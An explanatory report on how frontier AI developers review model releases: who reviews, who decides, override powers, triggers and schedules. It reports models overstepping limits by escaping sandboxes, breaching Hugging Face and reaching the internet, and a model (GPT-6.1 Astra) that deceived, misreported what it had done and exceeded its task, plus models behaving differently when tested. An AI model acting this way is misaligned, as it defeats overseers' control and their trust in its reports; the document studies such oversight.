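# How AI companies organise safety review of frontier model releases, and how often reviewers meet

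## What a safety review of a frontier model is

In a safety review of a frontier model, people inside an AI company examine the evidence on a new model's dangers and advise on whether the company should go ahead with it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those in OpenAI's GPT line and Anthropic's Claude line. The reviews concern very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for these reviews, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through its other safety work.

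The review comes after testing and before the decision. People often use "review" for all three, which makes it hard to tell who knew what and who made the decision.

### From training to release

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Internal deployment means the company's own staff use the model for practical work. External deployment, or release, means people outside the company get access.

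A new model starts out in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what it can reach. OpenAI relies most on containment at this stage because it has the least evidence that the model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Evidence starts to accumulate well before the model is finished. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for successful behaviour, staff track signs of misbehaviour from step to step. These signs help them decide whether to continue, change or pause the run, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

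Next, employees start to use the model, and monitoring systems track what it does on real tasks. OpenAI does not say clearly who approves this step. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its review body, so that body may not see every case.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on a model before release and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's review body. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts.

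If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the protections, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, receives the recommendation and makes the final decision. The review window runs from when the model is ready to test until that decision.

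OpenAI uses two thresholds to determine when it must have adequate protections in place. At the "High" level, it must have them before releasing the model. At the "Critical" level, it must have them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

### Four roles

OpenAI's first framework, which OpenAI (2023) issued in beta form, separated four jobs, and its 2025 revision kept most of that structure.

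| Role | Job | Holder at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team | Designs and runs the tests, writes up the results, forecasts what is coming | Preparedness team, as of 2023 |
| Review body | Weighs the results and the protections, recommends what to do | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decision-maker | Says yes or no and accepts the risk that remains | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Oversight committee | Supervises the decision-maker and can demand reports | Safety and Security Committee of the board |

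The most common mistake about safety reviews is to confuse the review body with the decision-maker. A headline that a safety group "cleared" a model usually means only that the group recommended release. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without its safety group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its view. The group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This power may matter as much as its recommendations, since a model outside the framework's scope need not go through this review.

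Testers and reviewers have different jobs, even when they work in the same department. A testing team can report that a model failed 70% of a set of hacking tasks. The review body has to ask whether the tasks were good ones, whether the team tried hard enough, and what a criminal could do with a model that completes the other 30%. People who have just spent weeks building a test are poorly placed to ask those questions about their own work.

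OpenAI's oversight committee can review a decision, and the full board can reverse one, but neither normally has to approve each release. Other companies assign these roles to different bodies with different powers.

### What the reviewers weigh

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, rather than what it would do for an ordinary user. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI has domain experts write questions covering the stages of such a project, including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. The company sets a score in advance, called an indicative threshold, and a result above it means the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The review body considers how sound the test was as well as the score.

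Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, so testers at OpenAI use the most powerful settings, the best supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The company still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users will later find better techniques.

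Testing a model with only one attempt per task can greatly understate what an attacker could achieve with it. Suppose a model solves a hard task on 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts, and can recognise a success, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Taking the best of several attempts is known as best-of-N. Anthropic (2026), in the public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledges that some of its early evaluations omitted this technique or did not prompt the model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps systematically.

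Safeguards are measures that keep a model's capabilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and restricting access to vetted customers. For a model that might cause harm by itself, they also include limits on its internet access and credentials. Safeguards need their own tests. For example, a company can measure how much effort skilled attackers need to get past the refusals, or how long staff take to fix a reported weakness.

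Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts in a year to get dangerous help from a model. Refusals stop 98% of them, which leaves 200. Monitoring catches nine in ten of those in time, which leaves 20. Reviewers judge whether the company can accept those 20, given what each could lead to. The calculation assumes that the two protections fail independently. An attacker skilled enough to get past the refusals may well be better than average at avoiding the monitoring, in which case more than 20 attempts would succeed.

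OpenAI initially tried to measure this remainder by running the same capability tests with and without protections. It dropped the method in 2025, calling it flawed. One fairly clear weakness is that a model that refuses every test question gets a low score, even though anyone who finds a prompt that defeats the refusals can still use the capability.

A safety case combines all this into a single argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines it as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. A simple one might claim that employees can safely use a certain model with tools. Three narrower claims would support this one, namely that the model cannot reach the open internet, that monitors will notice if it tries, and that staff will stop it quickly. Each needs evidence, such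 as failed escape attempts, detection rates on staged misbehaviour, and response times. The third claim could rest on a rule like the one in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), under which staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. This format lets a reviewer see which claim is weakest. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

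### Problems found and problems missed

In a safety review, a safety problem is a fact about a model or its safeguards that would change the reviewers' recommendation if they knew it. Reviewers find the problem if the evidence reaches them before the model moves to the next stage, and miss it if the model moves on first, whether or not the fact later comes out.

OpenAI found a problem with a model named Astra before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened security, widened its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*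 (2026) reported that development would slow until the right protections were in place. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had reached the Critical level, but under its framework, being unable to rule it out was enough reason to act.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a second case from the same summer. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model built to work autonomously for very long periods, and the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited use. The checks before internal deployment missed the problem, but staff found it before any release, so a tally of finds and misses has to state which stage it refers to.

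A safety review can miss a problem because reviewers misjudge the evidence or because the tests never produce it. OpenAI gives several reasons why tests may fail to produce the evidence: fixed tests cover failures that someone has already identified, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and some failures are so rare that they show up only after long observation.

A review's detection probability is the chance that it finds a problem that is present. Nobody can read this number directly off a company's records, because the records omit undiscovered problems. If a company learns of ten problems over a year and its reviews had found six, the apparent rate is 60%, but the real rate may be lower. For the same reason, a review that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety unless there is independent reason to think it would have found a problem if one were present.

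### Triggered and scheduled reviews

A triggered review starts in response to a specific event. OpenAI's list of triggers includes the planned release of a frontier model, a major change in how people can use an existing one, and an unexpectedly large gain in capability from a small update. A scheduled review takes place at fixed intervals. Anthropic combines the two approaches by publishing periodic Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together, and an update between reports when an individual model requires one.

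A triggered review depends on someone noticing the trigger, and a model that improves through many small updates may never set one off. Reviews held on a schedule avoid this problem, but a new danger can go unreviewed for weeks until the next date.

### Origins, and why the task has grown harder

Company reviews of this kind are recent. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and the policy came to tie stronger safeguards to specified levels of capability. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its first Preparedness Framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk and allowed release only if the grade, after protections, was "medium" or below. Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework soon afterwards, and Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both companies. All three have since revised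 their documents. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's third version, and Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026.

The early frameworks appeared when companies released big new models only occasionally. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing improved models more often, because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much additional training. It responded by relying more on automated tests, with slower expert studies to check that those tests still measure the right thing. This saves time on each release, but an error in an automated test can carry over from one model to the next until someone does the slower check.

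Internal use is the harder part of a safety review. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California later sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure is an allegation in a lawsuit, but OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run or other use in which models had tools.

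A review held only before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered some agents used only inside the company, provided they marked a substantial advance in capability, and OpenAI now plans to extend the framework across training as well as deployment. Reviewers would then have to judge models that are still changing, with incomplete evidence.

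## Who reviews, who decides and who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release the chief executive has approved. Other developers divide these powers differently, and most publish less about them. OpenAI's arrangements had two public tests in 2026, when the company paused some training in August and held back a finished model in September.

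### OpenAI's advisers and the chief executive

The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from several parts of OpenAI. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms and can return for another, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate.

The chair of OpenAI's review group makes any final decisions. OpenAI sets no voting rule, so a recommendation could go forward over the objections of most members. It also sets no minimum size for the group and doesn't bar people responsible for shipping a model from sitting on the group that judges it.

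Some of the group's work applies to more than a single release. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and form the basis for OpenAI's danger thresholds. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework and can ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence. If a risk develops suddenly, OpenAI can ask the group to handle a report urgently, and the chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

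The group's brief leans towards letting work continue. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. In practice, that favours putting conditions on a release, such as tighter access or better monitoring, over blocking it outright.

OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so reviewers who want three more weeks of testing get them only if the chief executive agrees to wait. The chief executive also decides each year who stays on the group and how much money and staff the safety work gets. The rules would therefore let the chief executive remove, within 12 months, an adviser who objected too often, though this does not mean it has happened.

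OpenAI employees have a modest check on the process. They can report suspected breaches of the framework and request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. An employee could therefore find out that the leadership had gone against the group's advice, but the public might not, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and does not explicitly promise to disclose disagreement.

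The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which ran the dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Saachi Jain held that post by late September. The advisory group oversees the framework together with the leader of the safety organisation, so a change of leader affects the review even when the rules stay the same.

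OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a second document, which the company maintains to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the largest risks. The release decision itself is covered in the 2025 framework. OpenAI does not say whether the Irish directors could hold back a model in Europe that the chief executive had approved.

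### The committee that can halt a release

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the full board could reverse a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee gained a stronger position six months later, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

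The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring. They agreed not to after obtaining 20 concessions, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, sets out California's side of the agreement.

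Under Delaware's terms, published by the state's official news service (Delaware News, 2025), the committee stays within the nonprofit rather than moving to the company that sells the models. It can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore does not have to prove that a model crossed a threshold. It could stop a release because the tests were poor or because its members did not trust the answers they were getting.

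Delaware also obtained a rule that directors of the public benefit corporation may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders. For example, they could not count lost sales as a reason against delaying a release for safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed the agreements in September 2026, still regarded the rule as the most important concession. On its face, though, the rule covers directors, and it is less clear that it also limits the chief executive, who ordinarily decides on releases as an officer of the company.

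The two published descriptions of the committee's power differ slightly. Not For Private Gain wrote in 2025 that the foundation has "approval rights" over safety decisions, which suggests that a release needs its consent. Delaware's wording describes a power to intervene. If the committee does nothing, a release can go ahead under a power to halt it but not under a right of approval.

The committee could realistically stay silent when something is wrong. After the restructuring, critics pointed out that it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. Such a group depends on the company to tell it about problems, and the company may not know about them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against both the foundation and the corporation, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped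 agents for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No committee could have acted on that information in time, whatever its legal powers.

### Anthropic's joint decision

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a safety officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous capability threshold. They also decided any related questions about deployment. This version was in force from October 2024 until the policy was rewritten in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

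As worded, that policy required both people to agree. An objection from the officer would therefore have carried more weight than one from OpenAI's advisory group, which the chief executive can set aside. But only two people made the decision, one of them a founder with a stake in the company's success, whereas OpenAI has a larger group look at the evidence.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversaw the chief executive and the officer. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust has the power to elect a majority of the board. If the chief executive and the officer chose to go ahead with a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with both bodies beforehand, but they did not need approval from either.

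Under Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This procedure covered the February 2026 rewrite, which replaced much of the old policy, so anyone who needs the current approval rules for a release should check the new text.

The Trust influences releases only indirectly. It cannot veto a model, but the directors it appoints can replace a chief executive who keeps ignoring the evidence. That process is slow, so it is poorly suited to a release decision that may take a week.

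### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers set out their decision rules in safety frameworks published in 2025. Google DeepMind's came closest to giving an internal body binding authority. The February 2025 version required a response plan when a model reached an early-warning level, and a corporate council had to review and approve the plan. This could be a body such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Flynn and colleagues introduced a third version that September, and the company updated it in April 2026.

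Microsoft gave the release decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Staff had to send them a recommendation arguing that the model's risk had been reduced to low or medium and that its benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The officers also had to judge whether staff had made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. Writing this duty down is useful because it makes someone senior accountable for the quality of the testing.

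At Meta, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk, and reviewers from other disciplines joined them as needed. A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more testing or required more protections. Under this arrangement, a review could include only people who worked on the product.

Amazon's testers had to report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the team building the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The security officer and counsel did not share the senior vice-president's interest in the model. Senior leadership then had to approve the protections before deployment.

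xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each main danger, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This makes it easy to know whom to blame. It does not create a group that weighs the whole case for a release, and xAI did not explain whether a risk owner could block one.

| Company and rules | Who reviews | Who appoints them | Advisory or binding | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
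| OpenAI, April 2025 framework and October 2025 agreements | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Chief executive or a designated person | Advisory on releases | Chief executive or a designated person; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release and the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic, policy to February 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified for the officer | Binding | Board, through its general powers |
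| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | One or more corporate councils | Not specified | Binding on the response plan | Not specified |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who prepare a recommendation | Not specified | Advisory | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates |
| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Not specified | Advisory | Leadership team |
| Amazon, 2025 | Testing team | Not specified | Advisory | Senior leadership |
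| xAI, 2025 | A risk owner for each danger | The company | Not specified | Not specified |

The table shows the main designs, but companies revise these frameworks often, so the entry for a particular firm may be out of date. At all the companies listed, executives or internal councils ordinarily make the release decision. Only OpenAI's row includes a body outside the operating company with express power to halt an individual release, and it has this power because two states negotiated for it.

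### The training pause of August 2026

OpenAI stopped work in stages. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, it stopped all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. The August measures included the halt to non-compliant work on Astra and the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. When OpenAI described these steps on 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

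Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. In a post on X quoted by Axios, chief executive Sam Altman gave a more general reason, saying OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety work. He also told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

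It is hard to tell how far a rule forced the pause. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of models at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Fortune treats the pause as OpenAI keeping that commitment. However, OpenAI let Astra training and testing continue where they met its new controls, which is consistent with the commitment if those controls amounted to a Critical standard but not if they were only a stopgap. OpenAI wrote both the commitment and the controls, and it also judged whether the controls satisfied the commitment.

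The 2025 framework also said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but the company was still rewriting it in August, after Astra had arrived. Axios reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Reviewers working from outdated rules have to improvise when the risks are greatest.

OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision to pause. Both of its August statements use "we", and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. Altman, the chief executive, publicly defended the pause, which suggests at least that he backed it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the advisers recommended the pause, went along with it or heard about it afterwards.

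Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own models in the same week. It had just published a 186-page report and argued that, with the safeguards described there, a pause on its most capable models would not be required. Both companies were judging their own safeguards, so the disagreement does not show which was more careful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that labs need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it by choice or are forced to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. Staff have some influence over these decisions because they can leave, though no framework lists this influence.

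The pause was short for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced the release of GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that it was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had first said 27 days earlier that it could not rule this out. It released the model with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model runs it monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a growing cost of frontier development.

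A second halt followed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in the network's address system to get limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's account, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order.

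These emergency powers belong to people well below the chief executive. Under the 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts, the safety, security and research teams pause an activity without a recommendation from the advisory group. OpenAI did not say in its August statement who may restart a run. That decision deserves at least as much scrutiny as the decision to pause, because the pressure to resume work comes once the alarm has passed.

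### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released that month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

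Jain said in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that OpenAI held off on releasing the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of what users had authorised, or on how it told them about its work. Rai, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

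Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. If a user asks an agent to fix a program and the agent finds that it lacks access to a file, a lazy model stops at once, while an overreaching one finds another way into the file and may not mention it. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which customers notice, but worse at staying within scope, which they might never see.

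In August, OpenAI held back Astra work because of the model's capabilities, then released the model once it was satisfied with the protections. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, and nobody cited a biological, cyber or self-improvement threshold as the reason. Such behaviour is still relevant under the 2025 framework, which also requires a safeguards report on misalignment for models with High or Critical capability. A habit of exceeding instructions would weaken any claim that the model reliably follows them. But the company has not publicly tied the decision to that rule.

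The reports attribute the choice to OpenAI as a company. Jain explained it, but neither report establishes who made the final decision or whether the advisory group recommended against release. The choice is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch date over safety, but weak evidence about which part of its system led to that choice.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company a fair amount of credit but argues that a private firm should not decide whether a model is released. The objection holds even if everyone involved in the decision acted well, because a company that can choose to hold back one model can also choose to release the next under the same people and rules.

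### Whether the chief executive should be able to overrule the reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The argument for making an adviser's "no" final is about incentives. A release brings in revenue, and Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing for expected stock market listings. The chief executive feels this commercial pressure more than anyone, while an adviser asked only about severe harm is less exposed to it. Making the "no" final would protect the adviser's judgement when blocking a release would cost the company the most money.

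The first argument against a binding committee is that it weakens accountability. If a model causes a disaster, the public and the courts can ask the chief executive why it was released. If a committee made the binding decision, the chief executive can blame the committee, and its members can blame one another. Advisers also see only part of the question because they do not run the company or bear the consequences of delay. They may give little weight to a late security fix or a product that would help doctors, and may find it easy to ask for one more test.

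The value of letting a leader override reviewers' objections depends on whether the leader uses that power well. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed releases have a serious safety problem, and reviewers object to 8 of those 10 and mistakenly to 10 of the 90 sound ones. Binding objections would stop 8 unsafe releases and needlessly delay 10 sound ones. The 2 unsafe releases the reviewers missed would go ahead whether or not objections were binding.

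If a chief executive could overrule the reviewers, one with good judgement might overturn 8 of the 10 mistaken objections and only 1 of the 8 correct ones. That would avoid 8 needless delays but let 1 serious problem reach the public. If such a problem has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the expected loss is $2 billion, and the overrides are worthwhile only if each avoided delay was worth more than $250 million. A chief executive who overturned half of all objections at random would avoid 5 delays but let 4 problems through, so each delay would have to be worth more than $1.6 billion. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who trust a chief executive to tell a false alarm from a real one will accept the override, while people who expect commercial pressure to decide which objections get overturned will not.

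Critics worry about a chief executive who releases a model against the advisers' advice, not about one who is more cautious than the advisers. A company could therefore require both to agree before a release and let either one stop it. This would answer much of the argument that the chief executive must be able to act quickly, since the urgent decision in an emergency is usually to stop. Reviewers could still hold up a model by never reaching a view, which OpenAI's rule against filibusters addresses. A deadline would also prevent this. If the group has not decided after, say, 10 working days, the question could go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release.

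Changing the override alone would achieve little at OpenAI, because the chief executive would still choose the members and the chair every year. Pressure now put on the decision would shift to the appointments. A binding vote needs members whom the chief executive cannot quietly replace. The Safety and Security Committee could, for instance, appoint them or have to approve their removal, but it would then need more staff, and more time than four volunteers can give.

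A more modest reform would let the chief executive keep the power to release a model against advice, but require them to give the committee written reasons each time. The company would also have to disclose each override within a set time. The chief executive would remain accountable, and after a few years outsiders could count the overrides and see how they turned out. OpenAI already documents the group's recommendations and reasoning, so this would add little work.

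All of these reforms concern release, but the Hugging Face breach happened before that stage. The Future of Life Institute separately urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins. That recommendation probably matters more than the one about the override, because OpenAI's worst incidents so far have started in its own research systems.

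## What triggers a review and how often reviewers meet

Most safety reviews start because a company wants to release a model. OpenAI has added checks well before release, and Anthropic now does much of its risk assessment on a schedule. Both companies still depend on staff noticing when a model has changed enough to need another review.

### OpenAI's list of triggers

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI reviews any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. It gives four examples:

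- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company
- any agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, including an important one that only staff use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if the change makes the earlier reports out of date
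- a small update, or a distilled model (one that learns from a stronger model's outputs), with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

A planned release is an easy trigger to notice because it has a date and a product team waiting for it. The other triggers require judgement. The trigger for small updates is probably the hardest to apply, because someone has to predict an update's gains before anyone can tell whether they are unexpected.

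Suppose a model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks at its last full review, and eight updates over the following year each add three percentage points. The model now completes 44%, but staff who compare each update only with the one before will see nothing unusual. They would have to compare it with the last reviewed version to see that the score has more than doubled. OpenAI does not specify which comparison to make. It also ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has judged to be below the High level, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

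Anthropic's 2024 policy dealt with gradual change more directly, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months (up from three in the first version) of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so a threefold gain in each counts as a ninefold increase. Under the six-month rule, the model in the example would have had a full assessment halfway through the year, when it completed about 32% of the tasks. Anthropic now covers much of this through its regular Risk Reports.

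A triggered review at OpenAI can be short. If a model's automated test scores stay below preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend nothing further. OpenAI also expects to reuse most safeguards from one deployment to the next, which leaves less to examine each time.

The review can also start early. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, OpenAI applies the framework to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The advisory group can ask for deeper study of any model that seems to be nearing the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite the framework, so these rules may change.

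### Urgent reviews and incidents

OpenAI reserves "fast-track" review by its advisory group for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because staff learn something that changes their view of a model's safety. It sets no time limit for these reviews and does not specify who may request one.

Some decisions cannot wait even for a fast-track review. When a research model got limited access to the internet on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours later. If they had classed the alert as top priority, OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have required a pause much sooner. A fast-track review would suit the days after such an event, when the immediate danger is over and someone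 has to decide the conditions for restarting.

An incident can also trigger a retrospective review. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI promised to take the results of its investigation to both the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, but only after staff had finished investigating. OpenAI published its account on 26 August.

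Smaller incidents can reach the advisory group too. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and that if staff disagree, the group decides. The group may therefore have to meet, or at least vote, when no release is planned.

### Reviews between research, internal use and release

The breach led OpenAI to tighten its requirements for training, testing and deployment. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes one safety review between research and internal deployment, and another between internal and external deployment.

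The first of these matters because it widens the model's access. A model in research works inside a sandbox, but once employees use it for their jobs, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞.

Before a model leaves the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and its "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can spot bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Some of these tests look for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of the company's own coding work to see how the model tends to behave on ordinary tasks. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for public users.

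For the second review, OpenAI runs more safety tests and has an automated system attack the model. Outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff also re-examine alerts from monitoring during internal use, looking for changes in the model's behaviour. Internal use provides evidence for the release decision if it lasts long enough for rare problems to appear.

OpenAI does not promise that the Safety Advisory Group will carry out these reviews, so a safety team could presumably approve a move to internal use by itself. The group would still have to see the reports for a model that the 2025 framework covers, but whether the framework covers an internal model depends on how large an advance the model is.

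Reviews between stages would not have prevented the July breach, because the models were still under test when it happened. OpenAI now disconnects the computers that run frontier training from the internet, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This testing runs continuously, so it does not depend on a scheduled review.

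Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require an earlier first check. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model and each time they start using one internally. At the start of training, assessors can learn little about the model because it does not exist yet, but they can check whether the sandbox is secure and whether anyone is monitoring, which were the safeguards that failed in July.

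### Anthropic's calendar

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets dates for several kinds of review. Some still depend on an event, but most recur regardless of what the company is releasing.

| Item | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report on Anthropic's models taken together | Every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer for approval, then the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; the public gets a version with redactions |
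| Analysis of a new internal model that poses significantly greater risks | Within 30 days of Anthropic determining this | The public |
| Analysis of a significantly more capable model | When Anthropic releases it | The public |
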